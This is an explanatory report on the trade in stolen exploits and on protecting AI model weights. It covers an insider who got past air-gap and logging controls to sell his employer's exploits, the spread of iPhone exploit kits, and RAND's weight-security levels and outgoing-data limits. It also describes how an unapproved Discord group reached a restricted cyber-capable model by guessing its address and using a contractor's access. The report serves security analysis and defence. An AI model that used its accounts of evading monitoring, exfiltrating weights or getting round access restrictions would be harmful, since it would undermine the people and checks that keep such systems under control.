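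Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* traces the sales through court records. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account as "John Taylor" and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. In September 2023 Operation Zero announced it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits, and that December Williams signed a $2 million contract for another tool. His last contract, in June 2025, was for $500,000. One deal included at least three months of support after the sale, at $10,000 a month.

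The contracts promised him about $4 million. He received $1.3 million, according to the sentencing announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period.

#### The controls he got past

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. This is a strong defence against remote hackers, but Williams had access from inside the company. He copied the code to a portable hard drive at Trenchant's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company. Then he sent it to the broker in encrypted form.

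Monitoring did not stop Williams either. He had "super user" access, so he could see all the activity, logs and data on the secure network, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Logs are of limited use against someone who can read them and knows what will set off an alarm. His years helping to protect Australian government networks would also have reassured anyone vetting him.

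The last control was the company's own investigation. In October 2024, 30 months after Williams's first deal, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant assigned Williams to supervise the investigator. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer whom the company suspected of leaking Chrome exploits, and the company later fired the developer. The developer told TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had taken nothing. Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for what Williams had done.

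The FBI caught Williams with evidence from outside Trenchant's network, including his contracts, receipts for the cryptocurrency and records of his anonymous email accounts. In July 2025 he told agents how an insider could most easily have removed the code without setting off an alarm. When they confronted him in August, he admitted removing it that way.

Like the CIA before Vault 7, Trenchant seems to have had no effective way to stop an insider from copying files to a removable drive. Requiring two people to approve every copy would have made the thefts harder, if the second person did not report to Williams. An investigator from the parent company might also have treated the general manager as a suspect.

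#### The loss and the sentence

On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million and says that Williams admitted the loss.

The $35 million figure came from Williams, who told the FBI he thought two of the eight items were worth about that much. His lawyer complained that the government had supplied a summary of the company's losses only the day before the hearing. In May the court ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris on top of the $1.3 million he already owed, as Zero Day reported. The evidence about the company's losses is sealed, so outsiders can't check either figure.

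Even the lower figure is far more than Williams earned from the sales. Operation Zero paid him an average of about $160,000 per component. A thief has no development costs to recover, so he can accept almost any price.

The harm to other people is harder to estimate. Prosecutors said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices, and the US Attorney thought foreign hackers had probably used them against many victims. But the government has never publicly identified the tools or a victim. The Justice Department did not say in its announcements whether anyone warned the makers of the vulnerable software so they could patch it.

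Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that nobody had shown Williams knew the broker would pass them to Moscow. Williams also said he had chosen the tools "least likely to create harm." This is hard to believe, because he sold to a firm that advertised its dealings with the Russian government. After learning that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero, he sold the Russian firm at least one more tool.

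On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The Treasury, as quoted by MeriTalk, said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name. One of those sanctioned was Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang, so the broker may have a link to ordinary crime.

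### Coruna's three users

A week after the sentencing, Google published its analysis of Coruna, the iPhone exploit kit that passed between at least three parties. Its 23 exploits formed five complete chains, which together covered the versions of Apple's iOS software released from September 2019 to December 2023.

When an iPhone visited a web page carrying the kit, hidden code identified the phone's model and software version and loaded the matching exploits. The kit stopped if the owner had turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts the phone's features to make attacks harder. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the kit used three times in 2025.

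| When | User | Intended victims | Time since the newest browser patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Customer of a surveillance company | A few chosen targets | 13 months |
| Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian spies | Selected iPhone users visiting hacked Ukrainian websites | About 18 months |
| End of 2025 | Thieves operating from China | Any vulnerable iPhone that visited fake finance websites | About 23 months |

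The last column counts from 22 January 2024, when Apple fixed the newest of the kit's browser flaws in iOS 17.3. Apple fixed two flaws deeper in the system later, in iOS 17.4 and 17.5, but an attacker needed the browser flaw to get in. Apple had patched everything in the kit by the time Google first saw it, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Coruna was still useful to thieves almost two years after Apple fixed its newest browser flaw, whereas WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch for EternalBlue.

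The thieves could use such an old kit because they didn't care whose phone they broke into. Suppose 2% of iPhones still run software old enough for Coruna to exploit. A spy who wants a particular minister's phone has at most a 2% chance of success, and probably less, because ministers have staff to update their phones. A thief who lures 100,000 iPhone owners to a fake currency exchange can expect about 2,000 of their phones to be vulnerable. An exploit loses value to spies faster than to thieves as it ages, which may be why Coruna reached the thieves last.

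The thieves added their own program at the end of the chain. It searched notes and pictures for bank details and for the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, and it could load further modules aimed at more than a dozen wallet apps. Some of the comments in its code looked to Google's analysts as if a language model had written them. On at least one site, the thieves mistakenly installed the developers' test version of the kit, with the internal names of the exploits still readable. Google learned the name Coruna from that version.

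### Evidence for and against a Trenchant origin

Google did not identify Coruna's maker and said it was unclear how the kit passed from one user to the next. Soon afterward, two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. One of them said that "Coruna was definitely an internal name of a component" and that many of the technical details in Google's report were familiar.

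Rocky Cole, a former NSA employee who co-founded the phone security company iVerify, also thought Trenchant and the US government were the best explanation, though not a definite one. He noted that the period of the kit's use fit the timing of Williams's sales. In an interview with WIRED quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), he said the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other modules publicly linked to the US government.

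Some smaller clues support the same conclusion. The developers wrote their comments in native English. Several of the exploits are named after birds, such as Cassowary and Bluebird, and Azimuth had earlier sold the FBI a tool called Condor. Many other programmers write good English and could choose bird names, so these clues would mean little without the evidence from the former employees.

The technical evidence concerns Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky found on its own staff's phones in 2023. Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed the NSA for hacking thousands of iPhones in Russia. Two of Coruna's exploits used the same flaws as Triangulation. At first, Kaspersky's Boris Larin warned against drawing strong conclusions from the overlap, because the details of both flaws had long been public and anyone could have written new exploits for them.

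Kaspersky then compared the code itself and announced in late March that it was confident the same author had written the kernel exploits in both Coruna and Triangulation (Kaspersky, 2026). (The kernel is the core of the operating system.) Coruna has five kernel exploits, and one is an updated version of the exploit from Triangulation. The update checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in late 2023, even though Apple had fixed the flaw before then. Kaspersky's analysts explained that all five exploits share the same underlying code. The developers had added the checks for the newer exploits, and the old one picked them up when they rebuilt the whole set.

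This makes it unlikely that a criminal assembled Coruna from public reports. The developers wrote two of the kernel exploits after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation, which also counts against the idea that somebody captured the kit from phones attacked in that campaign. The test version with its English comments is further evidence against capture, because developers don't normally send their comments to a victim's phone. Somebody probably passed on a copy that came from the developers or from a customer with unusually full access.

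Kaspersky has not named the author, however, and says it cannot link Triangulation to any known group or exploit company. The evidence that Trenchant built any of Coruna therefore comes mainly from two anonymous people. They would be able to recognize the company's work, but nobody has confirmed their account. L3Harris did not answer TechCrunch's questions. On the published evidence, Trenchant probably built at least part of Coruna.

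It is less certain that Williams leaked Coruna, which no public court document mentions. The eight components he sold could account for Coruna's 23 exploits, because Trenchant sold its products both singly and in bundles, and one "component" could have contained many exploits. His sales would explain how the kit reached Russian spies, and Operation Zero's alleged resale could explain how it spread further.

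It is also unclear who first used Coruna. If the surveillance company that Google mentions was Trenchant, its customer in February 2025 was probably an allied government using the kit as intended. If it was another company, Coruna had already leaked by then, and the suspected Russian spies may have been its third or fourth owners.

### DarkSword

Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second iPhone exploit chain that had reached several groups. According to Google, the chain used six vulnerabilities and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, much newer versions than Coruna could attack. Some of the flaws were still zero-days when the attackers used them.

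Google first saw DarkSword in early November 2025, on a fake Snapchat site aimed at people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month it appeared in Turkey, in activity linked to the Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense, and in January 2026 another PARS customer used it in Malaysia. From December 2025 to March 2026, the suspected Russian spies who had used Coruna in summer 2025 also used DarkSword on hacked Ukrainian websites.

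Coruna seems to have moved from one owner to the next as it aged, but DarkSword had several users within two months, and their copies differed. The Russian group's version could not attack iOS 18.7, although other groups had been doing so weeks earlier. The group behind the Saudi attacks had a version with faulty code for choosing between exploits, and its first update did not account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months before. Google concluded that someone may have written that update months before the group acquired it. Each group also installed a different spying program at the end of the exploit chain. These differences would be consistent with a supplier selling the same chain to several customers and letting them add their own spyware, though Google has not identified such a supplier.

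Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple fixed most of them before iOS 26.3 and the rest in that version. DarkSword's code also leaked onto GitHub, which made it available to people who could never have afforded to buy it. Criminals had quickly picked up the exploits published in the Hacking Team leak. The Chinese thieves' success with Coruna suggests that attackers will keep finding victims with DarkSword long after the patches.

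### Guidelines, export rules and sanctions

Governments have tried to control this trade through voluntary rules, export licences and sanctions. Britain and France lead the main diplomatic effort, the Pall Mall Process. On 11 November 2026, 14 participating governments adopted their first guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines ask companies to vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and monitor and report abuses. They also ask companies to stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and to "consider" remedies for victims.

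The Pall Mall Process's industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools are not binding and carry no penalties. Governments have endorsed them, but the companies they apply to have not. The United States supports them, while human rights groups think they fall short, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). They are less than a month old, so it is too early to expect companies to have changed much. They could still matter if governments, the spyware industry's main customers, refuse to buy from companies that ignore them.

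Export rules have more force, since a company that needs a licence to sell abroad can lose the sale if its government refuses. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in March 2026, explains how governments that support the Pall Mall Process's code of practice can apply such controls to hacking tools. But a licensing office can judge only the sales that companies declare. Williams did not apply for a licence, and a customer who secretly resells an exploit won't either. Licences can keep a tool from an openly abusive government, but they do much less to stop a leak from an approved buyer.

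The sanctions on Operation Zero were the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. They generally forbid Americans to deal with the broker and freeze any property it has within US jurisdiction, though a broker in St Petersburg may have little there. SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to get around US restrictions on Russian bank accounts. He could presumably set up another.

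The sanctions may have more effect on the people who supply exploits. An American researcher who sells Operation Zero a flaw they found themselves has stolen nothing, but now risks a penalty for dealing with the company. Some will decide the money isn't worth the risk. This could reduce the supply of new exploits to Operation Zero, but it can't recover the eight components Williams sold.

NSO Group has long maintained that it sells only to vetted government agencies, which use its products against terrorists and serious criminals. The French foreign ministry accepts that such tools have helped in intelligence work and against organised crime, but also points to their use against journalists, politicians and activists. Operation Zero similarly says in public that it works only with the Russian government and Russian companies. The US Treasury disputes this and alleges that customers in other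 countries have used the company's exploits in ransomware attacks.

Even an honest vendor that vets carefully can vouch only for the customers it knows about. Trenchant had some of the most trusted customers in the world, but its code still reached Operation Zero through one of its managers, whom customer checks would not have covered. To prevent this, a company would have to restrict and log its own executives' access to the code, and have someone the executives could not overrule review the logs.

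## How stolen model weights differ from stolen exploits, 2023 to 2025

Peter Williams carried Trenchant's exploits out on a portable hard drive, and the weights of many AI models would fit on one too. In 2023 and 2024, two AI companies lost control of model weights after giving copies to people they had chosen.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. OpenAI and Google let outsiders use their best models only through a chat application or an API. Meta let researchers it approved case by case download LLaMA, according to CyberScoop.

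The restriction lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that somebody posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan on 3 March. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Somebody also asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post from 4 March by a user who had loaded a version with 7 billion weights in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single expensive gaming card can provide.

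In June, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the early results in a US Senate (2023) letter to Meta. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot, Alpaca, from it but soon taken it down because it gave wrong and troubling answers. LLaMA would also write a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators feared fraud, spam and malware, but cited no crime committed with the model. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered offering an API instead.

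The second leak came from a customer of the French company Mistral. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. In users' first tests, reported by The Decoder, it mostly matched or beat the strongest model Mistral had published, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that Mistral had trained the model so the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

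The leaked copy of Miqu carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner identify whose copy was leaked. A watermark might discourage the next customer from leaking a model, but it has no effect on copies that strangers have already downloaded.

These mild results are poor evidence of what would follow the theft of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. LLaMA and Miqu were weak at hacking by later standards. Meta also released LLaMA's successor for anyone to download in July 2023, so having the leaked version soon gave little advantage.

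### What a thief can do with weights

A patch can make every copy of a stolen exploit useless, but stolen model weights don't depend on a flaw in the victim's computer. If a thief uses a stolen model to find flaws in a clinic's booking software, the vendor can patch each one, but the thief can keep using the model to look for more. The model's developer can't stop this by closing accounts on its own service, because the thief can run the model without an account.

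The thief can also train away the model's refusals. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that this would probably be easy. If the weights were public, Anthropic might therefore find it "difficult or impossible" to show that the model resists misuse.

Stolen weights are harder to run than stolen exploits because they need more hardware. Any laptop can run a typical exploit, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. A thief whose chips hold 100 gigabytes each would need to link at least ten of them. Few hobbyists could do this at home, though a criminal group could rent the machines and a large state would already own them.

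Running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND (2024) report, cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. It puts the computing cost of using a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At half a cent, $10,000 would buy 1.5 billion words. A thief with less efficient equipment would pay more. Any thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

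A stolen model may be harder to detect than a stolen exploit. Researchers can capture an exploit from a victim's device, but a model can stay on the thief's computers while only the attacks it writes reach the victim. The owner may never learn from those attacks that somebody has the weights. Because victims don't receive the model, they would also find it hard to copy, so weights should spread less through use than the NSA's exploits did.

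Weights and exploits also lose their value differently. A good exploit can work for years and then fail within days on every machine that installs the patch. A stolen model keeps its abilities, but better models overtake it. Miqu, for example, is hardly worth stealing today. A model that finds flaws becomes less useful to a thief once defenders have searched the same software with something stronger and fixed what they found, though it will still find flaws in programs that nobody has checked.

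The most important difference is that a capable model can produce new exploits. RAND's report distinguishes an attacker with two zero-days from one with fifty. Monitoring software and a second line of defence may stop the attacker with two, but the one with fifty can break through one defence after another. RAND expected only capable states to have such a supply. China, for example, requires researchers to report new flaws to the government before they tell the vendor. A thief with the right model might get a similar supply without such a law or a large research staff.

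### RAND's five security levels

Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind *Securing AI Model Weights*, told VentureBeat that the main concern was future models. Nevo thought it "eminently plausible" that these models would matter greatly to national security within two years.

RAND interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government to find out what it would take to protect model weights. It listed 38 ways to steal them, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to seizing a data centre by force. It included a method if there was evidence of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

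RAND cites EternalBlue, the Vault 7 files and APT31's copy of EpMe as evidence that capable attackers hold exploits that vendors don't know about. It uses Cobalt Strike and Metasploit to show that people with little skill can search for known flaws. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds, so RAND relied on the experts' estimates of how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers and disagreed about the strongest.

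Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker, and includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, a second login factor, updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a log of every sensitive action; outside testing |
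| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, approval by two people, no direct reading of the weights |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Separate protected sites, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, no phones nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or in a tamper-proof device that cannot release them |

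RAND assumes that some defences will fail. SL3 therefore calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, and each layer should hold even if an attacker gets through all the others.

RAND judged in its 2024 report that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Given this disagreement, the upper levels are best read as informed advice, not as the results of break-in trials with each class of attacker.

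### Copies, people and insiders

Several of RAND's measures would have prevented or hindered earlier leaks. At SL3, staff cannot make an extra copy of the weights, and no outside company has access to them. Meta and Mistral gave complete copies to outsiders, so one careless recipient could expose them. If each of 100 people with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. With 20 people, it is 18%.

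RAND suggests similar numbers for a company's own staff. At SL3, no more than 20 people could copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own programs on them through a connection that limits output. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

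A company can restrict access this far because people can use a model without seeing its weights. A researcher can send in text and get an answer back, or run an approved training program, while the weights stay on the server. An exploit developer, by contrast, has to read an exploit's code to improve it. The restriction still makes it harder for AI companies to debug models and study how they work, because much of the popular software for these tasks needs full access to the weights.

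Insiders carried out the thefts at the CIA, which did not monitor its users, and at Trenchant, where Williams could see the logs. Under RAND's scheme, nobody can edit the logs at SL2, and at SL3 several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy of the weights. At SL4, most employees cannot see some of the monitoring systems. Staff also know how to report a suspicion outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved, as one was at Trenchant.

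These rules would not stop a group of insiders who approved one another's requests, but none of the insiders known to have taken files from the NSA, the CIA or Trenchant seems to have needed a colleague's help.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are so large that they can take weeks to send over a slow connection, which gives their owner a chance to notice the transfer and stop it. Trenchant did not have this advantage, because exploit code is small enough to email.

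A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it at 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. The table compares this with slower connections and smaller copies.

| Outgoing limit | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Half a byte per weight (500 gigabytes) | A tenth of the size (100 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
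| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 5 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 10 gigabytes a year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |

A thief can compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. RAND notes that models often still perform decently at half a byte per weight, and the leaked copy of Miqu did well in tests despite being compressed this way. Many large models also consist of partly separate sections, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

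The last row matches RAND's example for SL3, a yearly limit of 1% of the size of the weights for researchers who run their own programs on them. RAND also suggests giving each researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take the full terabyte. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months for a copy a tenth of the size. The quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, far above 1% of a terabyte, so a company with a model of this size would have to make them much smaller to stay within the yearly limit.

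SL4 extends the limit to every connection, including the one that serves customers, and RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 characters of uncompressed text a second. All the customers of one protected site would share that output of roughly 270 words a second, so a popular chatbot would need many sites. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought they could be very effective without much disruption, while others said they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

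SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, 12 times as much as SL4 allows for a one-terabyte model. But several people must review and approve each transfer, so a thief could not steal the weights just by leaving a program running.

A limit on transfer speed works only if somebody is watching the connection. The CIA learned of its loss about a year after the theft. At 1 megabit a second, a thief could take a terabyte in about three months, a quarter of that time.

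Even a closely monitored network limit cannot stop someone like Williams from carrying data out on a pocket-sized terabyte drive. RAND's rules for an isolated network therefore include disabling the USB ports and checking that nobody brings storage devices in or out. SL4 bans phones and laptops near the weights. An intruder might also find a forgotten backup on a server with no limit, or change the limit if it is only a software setting. SL4 therefore enforces the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry data faster than the limit allows.

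The size of the weights also does not protect the knowledge of how to train a good model, because an employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation, which limits on network traffic will not slow down. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The company had not established that the model needed this standard, but could no longer rule it out. It applied the standard because it worried that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not because of hacking.

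The company added more than 100 security controls. To access the weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company computers run only programs on an approved list. Decoy systems help reveal intruders. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or related tasks.

Anthropic called its limits on the speed of outgoing data "preliminary" and did not publish them. In its announcement, the company expected the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting up the limits had already been useful, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

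The standard is meant to protect the weights from criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored hackers. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, or insiders working for a state. It also does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An employee in Williams's position would be one. The second approval would still hinder such a person, but Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop them. RAND's SL3 has a similar name but covers insiders more broadly.

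Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This is plausible for a state that already has weapons scientists. It would be less convincing for a model that finds software flaws, because even a very good state hacking unit can use more zero-days.

### The European Union's code of practice

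Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard for itself. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help AI developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Its security chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models.

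Companies that sign this chapter agree to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the chapter aims to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft, and that it also covers threats from insiders, such as employees.

A company's security is judged adequate against a "Security Goal" that the company sets, according to an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025). This lets the company match its security to what its model can do, but also gives it some say in which attackers it prepares for. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits that freedom a little. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

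The AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to a model or ordering a recall. Recalling a model from the European market does not recover stolen weights.

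## Restricted release of AI models that find vulnerabilities, 2026

Some of a model's customers may be attackers, and even perfect protection of its weights would not stop them from using it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI therefore vetted people who wanted to use their strongest models for security work. They hoped defenders would fix the worst software flaws before attackers had similar help from AI.

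### Who should get the head start

This strategy is known as differential access. If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, its developer can promote it to defenders, for example with discounts. A riskier model calls for managed access, in which the developer checks who the users are and monitors what they do. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer gives access only to a few selected defenders. Each step gives the developer more control but directly helps fewer people.

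| Scheme | Who uses the model | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for makers of security products for power, water and similar services | Many start-ups and established suppliers | An attacker can pose as a start-up |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Many independent researchers, under monitoring | Their requests look much like an attacker's |
| Rapid-response group | A few firms whose software many others depend on | Everyone else has to wait for their patches |
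| Testing as a service | Only the model's owner, which attacks clients' systems at their request | The owner has to carry out every test |

Developers usually reserve more capable models for defenders who are better able to keep them secure. This excludes many hospitals and water companies, which provide important public services but often have hardly any security staff. A clinic should probably not have its own login to a model that writes exploits. It could still benefit if its software vendor belonged to a rapid-response group with access to the model, or if the model's owner tested the clinic's booking form and sent it a report.

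### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to release it generally. It chose something close to the rapid-response group instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model for penetration tests and to search their own code and free software for flaws.

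Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to free-software organisations.

The company gave three examples of the model's abilities. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

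Outside tests broadly support Anthropic's claims about the model, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's promotion of it "fear-based marketing". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The research group Epoch AI compared results on about fifteen benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

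The partners' results are harder to dismiss as marketing because the partners had to fix what the model found. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. By then, the partners together had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

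On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, which all had to meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

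### The Discord group

A small group without Anthropic's approval gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it was announced. Its members met in a private Discord channel to collect information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later, after the group had shown it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

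An earlier theft from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, including Anthropic, helped the group. Attackers reached Mercor by tampering with LiteLLM, a free AI tool. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed the breach. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) records that the attack affected thousands of firms, that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed the Mercor breach, and that Meta stopped working with Mercor.

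According to Quiroz-Gutierrez and The Next Web, the data stolen from Mercor helped the Discord group guess the new model's web address, which followed the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. The address alone should not be enough to use a restricted model, but one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and seems to have provided the other access they needed.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning an outside contractor's systems. It had no evidence that the access had affected its own core systems or spread beyond the vendor. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes the investigation as still open and the vendor as unidentified. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome since.

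The group reportedly used the model regularly out of curiosity but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. This account seems to come from the group itself. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report", which suggests the company may not have noticed the intruders during those two weeks.

Nobody has reported that the group took the weights, so Anthropic could end the leak by closing the account. The group would still know about any flaws it had found using the model.

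David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also told Fortune that China must already have got in, arguing that a state could do it if a chat group could, but he offered no evidence.

### From a withheld model to looser filters

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's tests as evidence that the public GPT-5.5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos at cybersecurity. OpenAI reserved some of its models' help for users it had vetted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a two-tier system. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies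 the arrangements as GPT-5.5 Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber. It adds that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access the AI companies have given them.

Anthropic soon moved towards the same arrangement. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, alongside Mythos 5 for selected users. Fable 5 passed on some security requests instead of answering them, and an Anthropic manager told Axios that this would affect some legitimate work.

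In August, Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more defenders. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure free software. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Project Glasswing's members are moving to a level called Specialized Access.

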